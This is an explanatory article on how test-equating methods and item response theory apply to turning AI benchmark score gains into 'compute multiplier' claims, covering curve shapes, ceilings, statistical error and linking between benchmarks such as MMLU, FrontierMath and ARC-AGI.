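# Putting AI model scores on a common scale: test equating and claims that a technique is worth N times more compute

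## Background: benchmark scores, scaling curves and test equating

AI developers often state the value of a new technique as a multiple of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gives an example. Meta trained the language model Muse Spark with a rebuilt recipe, changing the architecture, the optimization and the selection of data. To judge the recipe, Meta's researchers fitted a curve to the results of a series of small models and compared how much compute the old and new recipes need to reach a given level of performance. They concluded that the new recipe matches the company's previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with "over an order of magnitude less compute", which makes the recipe worth more than ten times the compute. Such a multiple is called a compute multiplier or a compute-equivalent gain, a term from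 *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023).

The multiple depends on how one measures "a given level of performance". Researchers often use benchmark scores, which have a minimum and a maximum, rise unevenly between them as models improve, and are on a different scale for each benchmark. A five-point gain on an easy benchmark may not reflect the same improvement as a five-point gain on a hard one. Exam designers faced this problem long before AI researchers did, and developed a set of statistical methods called test equating to address it. These methods convert scores on one version of an exam to the scale of another, so that candidates who take the harder version are not disadvantaged.

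Laboratories use compute multipliers to choose what to build, since trying a recipe on small models costs far less than finding its faults in a large one. Forecasters also use them, commonly by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of the inputs to AI research, as Davidson (2026) describes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* If the ratio is high enough, the forecaster's model predicts an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that improve AI software speed up their own improvement without extra hardware. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is a compute multiplier per year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of it. The research group Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a set performance halves about every eight months, which is a multiplier of 2.8 a year.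 Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed about 4, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3.

Claims that a technique is worth N times more compute also matter to regulators, because some rules set thresholds in training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). A training recipe worth ten times the compute would match the capabilities of an older 10²⁵ FLOP model with 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. A limit on compute alone would miss such efficiency gains. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, who thinks these gains account for a very large part of the current acceleration in AI research.

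### Benchmark scores, floors and ceilings

A benchmark is a fixed set of items, each a question or task with a way to mark the answer. In the simplest case, an answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the score is the mean of these marks. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the standard definition of accuracy. A model that gets 600 of 1,000 items right scores 60%.

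The usable range of benchmark scores is often narrower than 0 to 100%. A model that guesses at random among four options gets about 25% of the questions right, and *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) puts the minimum at 50% for a test with two equally common answers. Faulty items also reduce the highest score a model can get by answering correctly. If the answer key is wrong on 5% of the items, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and a model can score higher only by reproducing the key's mistakes.

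Even carefully made benchmarks can contain errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, yet Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of them. Some of those errors may not have affected any scores, but the highest achievable score before the update could have been far below 100%.

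As models improve, their scores approach the maximum and the benchmark stops distinguishing between them, which researchers call saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, defines it as the loss of reliable discriminative power among the best models. Small differences between scores are unreliable because each score is an estimate from a limited number of items. GPQA Diamond, a widely used science benchmark, has 198 items. At a score of 90%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so a two-point lead at that level is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

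Scores can also cluster near zero. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) assembled 68 mathematical conjectures that were open as of August 2026 and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove them. GPT-6 Astra solved two, a score of 3%. Two systems that both scored zero on such a test could still differ a great deal in ability.

### Training compute and the scaling curve

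The compute needed to train a standard language model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments it reads in training. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) takes this rule from 2020 work by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. For example, training a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

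Compute is a natural yardstick because model performance depends heavily on it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there “Secret Sauce” in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models from 2022 to 2025 and found that training compute explains 80–90% of the performance differences at the frontier. They also found that some developers get better performance than others from the same compute. A compute multiplier is meant to express that kind of advantage.

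A scaling curve plots performance against training compute for models that share one recipe. Researchers draw the compute axis on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase covers the same distance. On an ordinary axis that runs to 10²⁶ FLOP, a model trained with 10²² FLOP would be one ten-thousandth of the way along, too close to every smaller model to tell them apart. A logarithmic scale also suits the way models improve. Their loss, a measure of how badly they predict the next token, falls approximately as a power of compute, L = A·C^(−α), where A and α are constants of the recipe. Under this formula, cutting the loss by a given factor always takes the same multiple of compute. If a technique is "worth ten times the compute", its curve reaches the same performance one tenfold step further to the left.

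The benchmark score bends even where the loss falls smoothly. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) derives the bend from a simplified task that takes k tokens, all of which the model has to get right. If its chance of getting each token right is e^(−L), where L is the loss, its chance of completing the task is e^(−kL). With k = 100, as the loss falls in roughly threefold steps from 0.1 to 0.03, 0.01, 0.003 and 0.001, the success rate rises from almost zero to 5%, 37%, 74% and 90%. These steps in loss are roughly equally spaced on the logarithmic compute axis, so the score follows an S-shaped curve, starting flat, climbing steeply and flattening again. On real tasks a model can get some tokens wrong and still succeed, and real loss does not fall all the way to zero, so the formula illustrates the mechanism more than it predicts scores.

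A mix of easy and hard items also produces an S-curve. A weak model solves only the few easiest items. Its score climbs fast as it improves through the range where most items lie, then slows when only the few hardest are left. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-curve directly to pass rates against the logarithm of compute spent on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. One parameter sets the curve's ceiling, and two others set where it climbs and how steeply. Leaving out the very early, low-compute stretch made the fits more stable.

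To measure the effect of prompting, or of any other technique applied after pretraining, researchers have to use task performance, which usually means a benchmark. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes loss as a common measure for comparing developers, but *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same pretraining loss in OpenAI's published figures, although they are almost three years apart. Loss also varies with the dataset and with how a developer tokenizes text, so comparing it across model families raises its own conversion problem.

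### The item response curve and the logit

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models from educational testing that treats a score as the visible result of an underlying ability. Its two-parameter version gives the probability that a test taker answers an item correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the ability of the test taker, which can be a student or a language model. The item has a difficulty b, on the same scale as ability, and a discrimination a, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes b. When θ equals b the probability is exactly one half. For an item with b = 1 and a = 1.5 the formula gives:

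| Ability θ | Probability P | Odds P/(1 − P) | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 0.22 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 82% | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 95% | 20.1 | 3.0 |

Each row adds one unit of ability. The first two steps each raise the probability by 32 points, and the third raises it by 13.5. The last column gives the logit, ln(P/(1 − P)), which is the logarithm of the odds. The logit is the inverse of the curve, so it is linear in ability: logit(P) = a(θ − b). The same change in probability changes the logit more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the logit, and going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75.

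An item with the same difficulty but a discrimination of 0.5 would separate these models much less, with the probability of a correct answer being 38% at θ = 0 and 62% at θ = 2. Hofmann and colleagues fitted the two-parameter curve to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks and found that many of the items with low discrimination are mislabeled. This is as expected, because strong models have no advantage on a question whose labeled answer is wrong.

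The plain curve runs from 0 to 1 and so ignores floors and ceilings. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, use a four-parameter version with a guessing rate c and a maximum d:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Its inverse replaces the logit with ln((P − c)/(d − P)), and the correction can be large. A score of 40% has a plain logit of −0.41. If the test offers four options, so that guessing alone earns 25%, the corrected value is −1.39. (Strictly, these formulas describe single items. A whole benchmark's response curve is the average of its items' curves, and it climbs more gently than they do when their difficulties are spread out.)

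Zhou and colleagues fitted their version to 12 models on 11 benchmarks containing 41,871 items. The difficulty of the hardest items rarely exceeded 1.0, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 had abilities well above 3.0. If discrimination is 1 and the success rate has no floor above 0 or ceiling below 1, a gap of 2 between ability and difficulty gives a model an 88% chance of success on the hardest items. Twelve models is a small sample for estimating abilities precisely, but a gap this wide indicates that the benchmarks are saturated for the top models.

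*Two AI Metrics Diverged* also argues that underlying capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. If that holds, each step from one row of the table to the next takes the same multiple of compute, say tenfold. A technique that lifts a model from 50% to 82% on this item would then be worth ten times the compute, and so would one that lifts it from 82% to 95%, even though the first gain is more than twice as large in percentage points.

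### Where equating comes from

In the First World War, the US Army needed several versions, or forms, of its Army Alpha intelligence test so that recruits could not cheat by memorizing the answers. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes how the developers assigned items to forms at random, checked the difficulty of each form, and treated raw scores on the forms that passed the check as interchangeable. Otis and Thorndike in 1922, and Kelley in 1923, discussed formulas for converting scores between tests that did differ. In 1938 the SAT, the American college admissions test, had two editions taken by different groups of students, so a lower average on one edition could mean harder questions or weaker students. In 1941 the SAT began to use anchor equating, which separates the two explanations by using a set of questions that both groups answer.

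Benchmarks also have editions. Comparing a FrontierMath score from before June 2026 with one on the corrected version is much like comparing SAT results from different editions, and the many problems that appear in both versions can serve as an anchor. Replacing a saturated benchmark with a harder one is a bigger change. Exam makers try to make their forms equally difficult, and equating removes the unintended differences. A successor benchmark is meant to be harder, and it may also involve a different kind of work. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, whereas every item in FrontierMath Erdős was a question that mathematicians had not yet settled. Moses reserves the word "equating" for forms that a testing programme builds and administers in the same way. Converting scores between a benchmark and a successor of this kind is therefore called linking, the broader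 term for any conversion of scores on one test to the scale of another.

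## Turning a score gain into a compute multiplier

Davidson and colleagues define the compute multiplier in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with the baseline recipe, using compute C, and measure its score.
2. Measure the score of a model that has the technique and the same training compute C.
3. Estimate C′, the compute with which the baseline recipe alone would reach the score from step 2.
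4. Report N = C′/C.

Step 3 needs the baseline's whole scaling curve, but step 1 gives only one point on it. Davidson and colleagues also ask for compute-optimal training, meaning that no smaller compute budget would have reached the same score. If the larger baseline models aren't trained this way, their scores are too low for their compute, so the baseline seems to need more compute than it does and N comes out too high.

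Suppose a baseline recipe scores 50% on a 500-item benchmark with 10²³ FLOP and 88.1% with 10²⁴ FLOP. A model with the technique, also trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, scores 95.3%. Nobody has trained a baseline model that good, so C′ has to be extrapolated from the baseline curve. The same three scores give N = 1.5 if the curve is a straight line in percentage points against log compute, 3.2 if it is logistic (the S-shape of the item response curve), and 6.0 if it is logistic but levels off at 97%.

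### Rescaling the scores does not change N

The benchmark's uneven scale does not by itself cause this spread, even though a point near the top is harder to gain than a point in the middle. If the baseline's score B(C) rises with every increase in compute C, and the technique scores s, then C′ is the solution of B(C′) = s.

If we replace every score x with g(x), where g is any strictly increasing function, such as the logit, the baseline curve becomes g(B(C)) and the technique's score becomes g(s). The new C′ then solves g(B(C′)) = g(s). Because g never gives the same output for two different inputs, this equation holds only where B(C′) = s, so C′ and N are unchanged. If someone trained a baseline model with 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and it scored exactly 95.3%, N would be 3.2 whether the scores were in percentages, logits or any other scale that keeps their order.

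Compute itself can also serve as the scale. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) uses it this way for agents that play video games, where scores can be very uneven. In StarPilot, for example, an agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. The paper replaces the score with "intrinsic performance", the least compute that any model in a given family needs to reach the same score. Davidson and colleagues note that the compute multiplier is a ratio of two such quantities.

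The proof requires that the baseline curve be known where it reaches the technique's score, and that the same g apply to the final scores of both the baseline and the technique. Giving some items more weight than others can change N if the technique helps more on some items than on others, because reweighting is not a rescaling of the final score.

### The shape of the baseline curve

In the example the first condition fails, because the curve is known at only two points and neither is at 95.3%. The straight line climbs 38.1 points per tenfold increase in compute. The technique scores 7.2 points above the larger baseline model, which is 0.19 of a tenfold step, so the multiplier is 10^0.19, or 1.5. For the logistic curve, the three scores become logits of 0, 2.0 and 3.0. The baseline climbs 2 logits per tenfold step and the technique adds 1 more, which is half a step, so the multiplier is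 10^0.5, or 3.2. With a ceiling of 97%, ln(p/(0.97 − p)) replaces the logit and the scores become 0.06, 2.29 and 4.03. The technique's gain is then 0.78 of a step, so the multiplier is 10^0.78, or 6.0.

The straight line is easy to reject because it reaches 100% at about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so no technique tested at 10²⁴ FLOP could get a multiplier much above 2. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) observes that benchmark scores generally follow a roughly S-shaped curve as compute grows.

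Choosing between the two logistic curves is much harder. Suppose the developer does a third baseline run with 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The plain logistic curve predicts a score of 95.3%, and the curve with a ceiling predicts 93.9%. With 500 items, the standard error is about 1 point, so a run with three times the compute of the last one would barely separate N = 3.2 from N = 6.0. Checking the answer key for mistakes would probably be cheaper and more informative. The check would have to be careful, though, because lowering the ceiling from 97% to 96% raises N to 12.

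These problems are much smaller if the technique's score falls between two baseline scores. Suppose the developer also applies the technique to the smaller model, trained with 10²³ FLOP, and the model scores 73.1%. The table gives N for both tests.

| Curve through the two baseline scores | N at 10²³ FLOP (score 73.1%) | N at 10²⁴ FLOP (score 95.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in percentage points | 4.0 | 1.5 |
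| Logistic | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Logistic with a 25% floor | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Logistic with a 97% ceiling | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The four estimates of N range from 3.0 to 4.0 between the two baseline scores, and from 1.5 to 6.0 beyond them. If the plain logistic curve is the true one, a straight line through the two baseline points lies below the curve between them, so it understates the baseline's performance and overestimates N. Past the second point, the line lies above the curve and N comes out too low.

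Extending a straight line can cause far larger errors near the floor. On the same logistic curve, the baseline would score 1.8% with 10²¹ FLOP and 11.9% with 10²² FLOP. If a technique lifts the second model to 50%, N is 10, since the baseline reaches 50% at 10²³ FLOP. A straight line through 1.8% and 11.9% gives N of about 5,800 because it leaves out the curve's steeper rise above 11.9%. Davidson and colleagues used straight lines for some of their estimates and called a few of the results "implausibly high".

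Loss has the same problem, but with a floor instead of a ceiling. In *LeRoPE*, Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) tested a small change to how language models encode each token's position. They trained models of five sizes, from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, with and without the change. At the largest size, the baseline needed 3.4% more compute to match the loss of the modified model. They calculated this figure by drawing straight lines between the baseline's losses on a logarithmic compute axis. An ordinary compute axis would have inflated N, because the loss curve falls well below a straight line between two models that are far apart on that axis.

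Karypis and colleagues also tried the more common method of fitting L = A·C^(−α) + E, where E is the loss that no amount of compute removes. Five models were too few to determine E. Every value of E from 0.3 to 1.0 fitted the baseline to within 0.006 nats (the unit of loss), but N at the largest size ranged from 0.98 to 1.12 across those values. A multiplier below 1 is impossible here, since the changed models had the lower loss at every size. They kept the straight segments as their main method and used the fitted curve only as a check.

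The assumed slope matters more as the extrapolation gets longer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The models had at most 29 million parameters, and the fitted curves matched the data closely, with R² of at least 0.98. Extended to the compute budgets of 2023 and combined with estimates for other innovations, the curves gave a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. Changing the difference between the two designs' scaling exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gave totals from 485 to 35,860 times. A close fit to small models is therefore weak evidence for a multiplier at a scale many orders of magnitude larger.

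The reason to rescale scores before fitting a curve is that some scales are easier to extrapolate on than others. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) compared two measures of game-playing agents, the mean score per episode and a variant of the Elo rating used in chess. The Elo variant was much more predictable as compute grew. Converting benchmark scores to logits also makes them easier to extrapolate, provided that the floor and ceiling are right.

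### When the data give only a lower bound

If more compute never lowers the baseline's score, the order of the scores limits N without any other assumption about the curve. The smaller model with the technique scored 73.1%, between the baseline's 50% at 10²³ FLOP and its 88.1% at 10²⁴ FLOP, so N is between 1 and 10. The larger model with the technique scored above every baseline model, which gives only a lower limit. N is greater than the compute of the largest baseline model divided by the compute of the model with the technique. Both used 10²⁴ FLOP, so the data show only that N is greater than 1.

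This is the right figure to report unless there is independent evidence for the shape of the curve, such as longer scaling curves from similar models on the same benchmark. A developer could add that N would be about 3 on a logistic curve without a ceiling, as long as they state that assumption next to the number.

Testing the technique on a small model gives a more useful bound. If a model with the technique and 10²³ FLOP beat the baseline model with 10²⁴ FLOP, N would be greater than 10, whatever the shape of the curve. Davidson and colleagues relied mostly on bounds of this kind, searching published results for small models that used a technique and outscored larger models without it. The lead has to be larger than the noise, and the larger model has to be well trained, because an undertrained one is too easy to beat.

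Sometimes C′ does not exist. If the baseline levels off at 94% and the technique reaches 95.3%, no amount of compute closes the gap. Gundlach and colleagues treat the multiplier as undefined in such cases, though people informally call it infinite. A very large N also needs care when the technique's score is just below the baseline's ceiling, because it may reflect how little compute helps on the benchmark more than how much the technique helps. For example, chatbots without tools cannot browse the web at any size, so a compute multiplier for adding a browser means little on a test that requires browsing.

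### How precise the multiplier is

Even with the right curve, noise in the scores carries over into N. If the technique's score is too high by a small amount, the point where it meets the baseline curve moves to the right by that amount divided by the slope of the curve. So

standard error of log₁₀ C′ = standard error of the score / slope of the curve,

where the slope is the rise in score per tenfold increase in compute. Since this is an error in a logarithm, it turns into a factor by which N may be too high or too low: 10 to the power of the standard error.

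For n items marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score p as √(p(1 − p)/n). A logistic curve that climbs k logits per tenfold step has a slope of k·p(1 − p). Dividing the first by the second gives 1/(k√(n·p(1 − p))). With 500 items and k = 2, as in the example, the results are:

| Technique's score | Standard error of the score | Slope per tenfold compute | Error factor for N |
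|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 points | 50 points | 1.11 |
| 95.3% | 0.9 points | 9 points | 1.28 |
| 99% | 0.4 points | 2 points | 1.68 |

N becomes less certain near the ceiling, even though the scores' standard errors are small, because the slope shrinks faster than the standard error does. A model that scores 99% on 500 items has made five mistakes, and one fewer would raise N by 30%. If the curve has a 97% ceiling, the slope at 95.3% is 3.7 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the error factor is 1.8 instead of 1.28.

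*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a model that scored 89.5% on 200 grade-school math questions before training and 90.5% after. If scores rise by 2 logits for each tenfold increase in compute, that gain would make the training worth 1.14 times the compute, with an error factor of nearly 1.5 from the noise in both scores. The guide recommends reporting no meaningful gain.

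The baseline's scores are noisy as well. In the running example, the curve passes through 88.1% and then extends for another half a tenfold step in compute, so an error in that score counts one and a half times. That error adds about as much uncertainty as the error in the technique's score, while the error in the 50% score adds little. If the three errors are independent, combining them raises the error factor from 1.28 to 1.41. The 95% interval around N = 3.2 is then 1.6 to 6.3, which doesn't include uncertainty about the shape of the curve.

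Assuming that the models' errors are independent overstates the combined error when all the models answer the same items, since an unusually easy set of items raises every score. Miller recommends taking the difference between two models item by item, which removes the error they share. If the technique's marks and the larger baseline model's marks have a correlation of 0.4, the combined error factor falls from 1.41 to about 1.31.

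How much error to count also depends on what N is meant to describe. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's own items, so the only noise comes from a model answering the same item differently on different attempts. Generalized accuracy is performance on all similar items, of which the benchmark is a sample, so the error also includes chance variation in which items were chosen. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes.

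Miller calculates that when a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items and it answers each item once, a third of the variance in its score comes from the choice of items and two thirds from the answers. For a score of 50% in the running example, the error factor is 1.11 if the items are a sample and 1.09 if they are fixed. With four answers per item, these fall to 1.08 and 1.04. As the number of answers grows, the fixed-item factor approaches 1, but the sampled-item factor never falls below 1.06, because repeating the same items gives no information about items outside the benchmark. A claim that a technique is worth N times the compute "at mathematics" therefore requires the sampled-item factor, while the fixed-item factor is enough for a claim about a single named benchmark.

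The standard error is larger when test questions are related. In reading tests, several questions often share one passage, and multilingual tests repeat each question in several languages. Miller used results from Anthropic's models to compare the usual standard error with one that accounts for such groups. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the usual one. Tripling the error in the running example would increase the factor of 1.28 to about 2.1.

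None of these formulas accounts for random variation between training runs. Models trained with the same recipe differ slightly because of their random starting weights and the order of their data. Karypis and colleagues repeated their 217-million-parameter runs with three random seeds and found that the change lowered the loss by three to seven times the usual variation between seeds. They could detect such a small effect only because loss is a very fine measure. A developer would need close to 40,000 items to distinguish a multiplier of 1.034 from 1 on a benchmark like the one in the example, even at the 50% mark, where the curve is steepest, and with no variation between training runs.

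### Averages and changed benchmarks

Developers often average a model's percentages over several benchmarks and compute the multiplier from the average. Rescaling each benchmark before averaging can change N, because the proof covers only rescaling the final score. Suppose a second, harder benchmark has the same logistic slope, but the baseline reaches 50% on it only at 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the baseline scores 88.1% on the easy benchmark and 11.9% on the hard one, an average of 50%.

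A technique worth 3.2 times the compute on the easy benchmark and nothing on the hard one raises the average score to 53.6%, which corresponds to N = 1.5 on the baseline's average curve. If the same gain is on the hard benchmark instead, the average rises to 57.5% and N is 2.2. The average rises more in the second case because 3.2 times the compute adds 15 points on the hard benchmark and 7 on the easy one. Averaging logits gives N = 1.8 in both cases, which is the geometric mean of 3.2 and 1. It is safer to report N for each benchmark, and to take a geometric mean only if a single number is needed.

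Rescaling scores before averaging them can also change a ranking. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how much AI agents can speed up existing programs, reports the effect of scoring each agent on each task by its progress from the original program to the best speedup any agent achieved. The best speedup was 1.002 times on one task and 89 times on another, yet both earned full marks. GPT-6 Astra and Hy4-Preview stayed in the top two places and Hy3 stayed last, but the agents between them changed order.

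The last condition of the proof, that the same g applies to both sides, fails when the technique and the baseline are scored on different tests. Even small differences between the tests can violate it. *What Broke & Why* requires running a trained model and its baseline through the same script, with the same prompts, answer extraction method and number of items. If the technique is scored with a new script that recognizes correct answers the baseline's old script missed, some of the measured gain comes from the script.

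Moving to a new benchmark is a larger change of the same kind. Suppose the baseline curve comes from the old benchmark, and the technique scores 73.1% on a harder successor. Reading that score off the old curve gives C′ = 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP and N = 0.32, as if the technique had wasted two thirds of the compute. The score first needs converting to the old benchmark's scale. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) makes such conversions possible by fitting a rising curve for each benchmark that gives the expected score at each level of a shared ability. But the conversion applies only to the technique's score, so its errors no longer cancel. On a curve that climbs 2 logits per tenfold step, a conversion that is off by half a logit makes N wrong by a factor of 1.8.

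## Deciding what kind of link two benchmarks allow

A developer who has measured the baseline on one benchmark and the technique on another can often avoid converting scores by running the baseline models on the second benchmark too. This takes far less compute than training them did. It isn't possible if the baseline models are no longer available, and it doesn't help if no single benchmark covers the whole range from the weakest baseline model to the best model with the technique.

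The ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks has this second problem. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a table published by the nonprofit that runs the series, ten models score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest benchmark. Seven of them also have ARC-AGI-3 scores, which range from 35% to 100%. Grok 4.5 scored 87.2% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 0.32% on ARC-AGI-3. A curve from Grok 4.5 to the best current models would need ARC-AGI-1 for the weaker models, ARC-AGI-3 for the stronger ones, and a link between the two benchmarks.

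### Three kinds of link

In their chapter on linking in the 2006 edition of the handbook *Educational Measurement*, Paul Holland and Neil Dorans sort links into equating, scale alignment and prediction.

Equating is the strongest kind of link. If it converts 73% on a new form of a test to 81% on the old form, the converted score can be used for every purpose that an 81% earned on the old form can, including reading C′ off a baseline curve measured on the old form.

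Scale alignment makes the scales of two tests comparable without making the scores interchangeable. American colleges use tables that match SAT scores to scores on the ACT, a rival admissions test. Matched scores are about equally rare among students who took both tests, but a particular student might do much better on one than on the other. Schools use another form of alignment, vertical scaling, to put tests for successive grades on one scale of growth. This is the closest parallel to linking a benchmark to its harder successor.

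Prediction estimates, with a margin of error, the score a test taker would get on a test they haven't taken. The two tests don't need to measure the same thing, as long as their scores are correlated.

The same calculation can produce different kinds of link. Moses lists the standard designs for collecting the data and notes that they are used both to equate alternate forms of one test and to link distinct tests. Two developers could apply the same formula to the same number of shared models, and only one might be justified in treating the converted scores as interchangeable.

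### Why a prediction cannot serve as a conversion

The obvious way to convert scores is to fit a regression line to models that took both tests. If x is a model's score on the new benchmark and y its score on the old one, the line is

ŷ = μ_y + r·(σ_y/σ_x)·(x − μ_x),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the shared models' scores on each benchmark and r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. The aligned score comes from the same formula without r, so a model two standard deviations above the mean on one benchmark is also two above it on the other.

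A model trained using the technique with 10²⁴ FLOP scored 73.1%, or 1 logit, on a harder successor to the old benchmark. Suppose the models tested on both benchmarks average −1 logit on the successor and +1 on the old benchmark, with a standard deviation of 1 on each and a correlation of 0.8. The technique's model is then two standard deviations above their mean on the successor. Alignment puts it at 3.0 logits (95.3%) on the old benchmark, while regression predicts 2.6 logits (93.1%).

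Regression in the other direction uses a different line. If the developer predicts what the baseline models would have scored on the new benchmark and reads the technique off that curve, the shrinkage applies to the baseline instead. On the running example's baseline curve, which climbs 2 logits per tenfold increase in compute, the results are:

| Conversion | N |
|---|---|
| Predict the technique's score on the old benchmark | 2.0 |
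| Align the two scales, in either direction | 3.2 |
| Predict the baseline's scores on the new benchmark | 5.6 |

The developer could nearly triple the multiplier by choosing which set of scores to convert. Converting a score and then converting it back also doesn't recover the original. The technique's 73.1% becomes 93.1% on the old benchmark, and predicting back from 93.1% gives 57%. Each conversion multiplies the score's distance from the mean by r, so the two together multiply it by r², here 0.64.

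The pull toward the mean is reasonable for a prediction. Part of a very high score is usually luck, or a strength specific to that test, so a model from the same group with such a score will on average do less well on another test. But a model with a new technique isn't a random draw from the baseline models, because the technique is meant to move it away from their average. Shrinking its score toward that average removes some of the effect the developer wants to measure.

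How strongly regression pulls predicted scores toward the mean depends on which models are in the group. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) fits a regression line to six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The published confidence interval implies a correlation of about 0.99 on the logit scale, so regression and alignment give almost the same slope. If the models' spread in ability were a quarter as large, with the same scatter around the line, the correlation would be about 0.88. Regression therefore distorts the link most when all the shared models are close to the frontier.

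### The same construct under the same conditions

Aligned scores count as equated only if the two tests and the conversion between them meet six requirements. The tests must measure the same construct, under the same conditions, with equally high reliability. The conversion must be symmetric, equitable to test takers, and the same for every population.

A construct is the knowledge or ability that a test is meant to measure. Exam makers keep it constant by writing every version of a test to one specification, which fixes the topics and types of question. The versions of FrontierMath before and after its June 2026 corrections come close to measuring the same construct. MMLU and MMLU-Pro do not, because MMLU-Pro changed the selection of items, the answer options and the amount of reasoning required, as Costa notes. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, add that a single MMLU-Pro question may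 draw on factual recall, command of language and several forms of reasoning, so when the score rises, it is unclear which of these has improved.

On the logit scale, Costa's line has a slope of 0.976, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 1.16. A slope of 1 would mean that MMLU-Pro is harder than MMLU by the same amount for every model. In raw percentages the slope is 1.31, which would suggest that MMLU-Pro also spreads the models further apart. Neither the slopes nor a close statistical fit shows that the two tests measure the same thing. Larger models tend to know more facts and reason better, so a test of facts and a test of reasoning can correlate almost perfectly across them. The correlation no longer holds when a technique improves one ability but not the other, as reinforcement learning on mathematics problems might.

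The second requirement, the same conditions of measurement, covers everything about how the test is given, such as time limits and whether students can use calculators. Jo and Wilson argue that conditions matter even more for AI systems. The usual statistical models treat a test taker's errors as random, but a change in a question's phrasing, a sampling setting or the preceding conversation can shift a language model's performance systematically. Averaging over more items doesn't remove such a shift.

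ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to work out, is an extreme example. ARC Prize runs it with two harnesses (software that connects a model to the test). The standard harness is the same for every provider, and the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own memory management tools, which can preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness in November 2026.

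No increasing function can convert one set of scores into the other, because the order of the models changes. On the standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3%. In ARC Prize's results table, where the scores evidently come from the adapter, Fable trails Astra by 97.7% to 100%. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so chance may explain this small gap near the ceiling, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon shows the same problem. It scores 97.5% with the adapter, about level with Fable, but is 31 points behind Fable on the standard harness.

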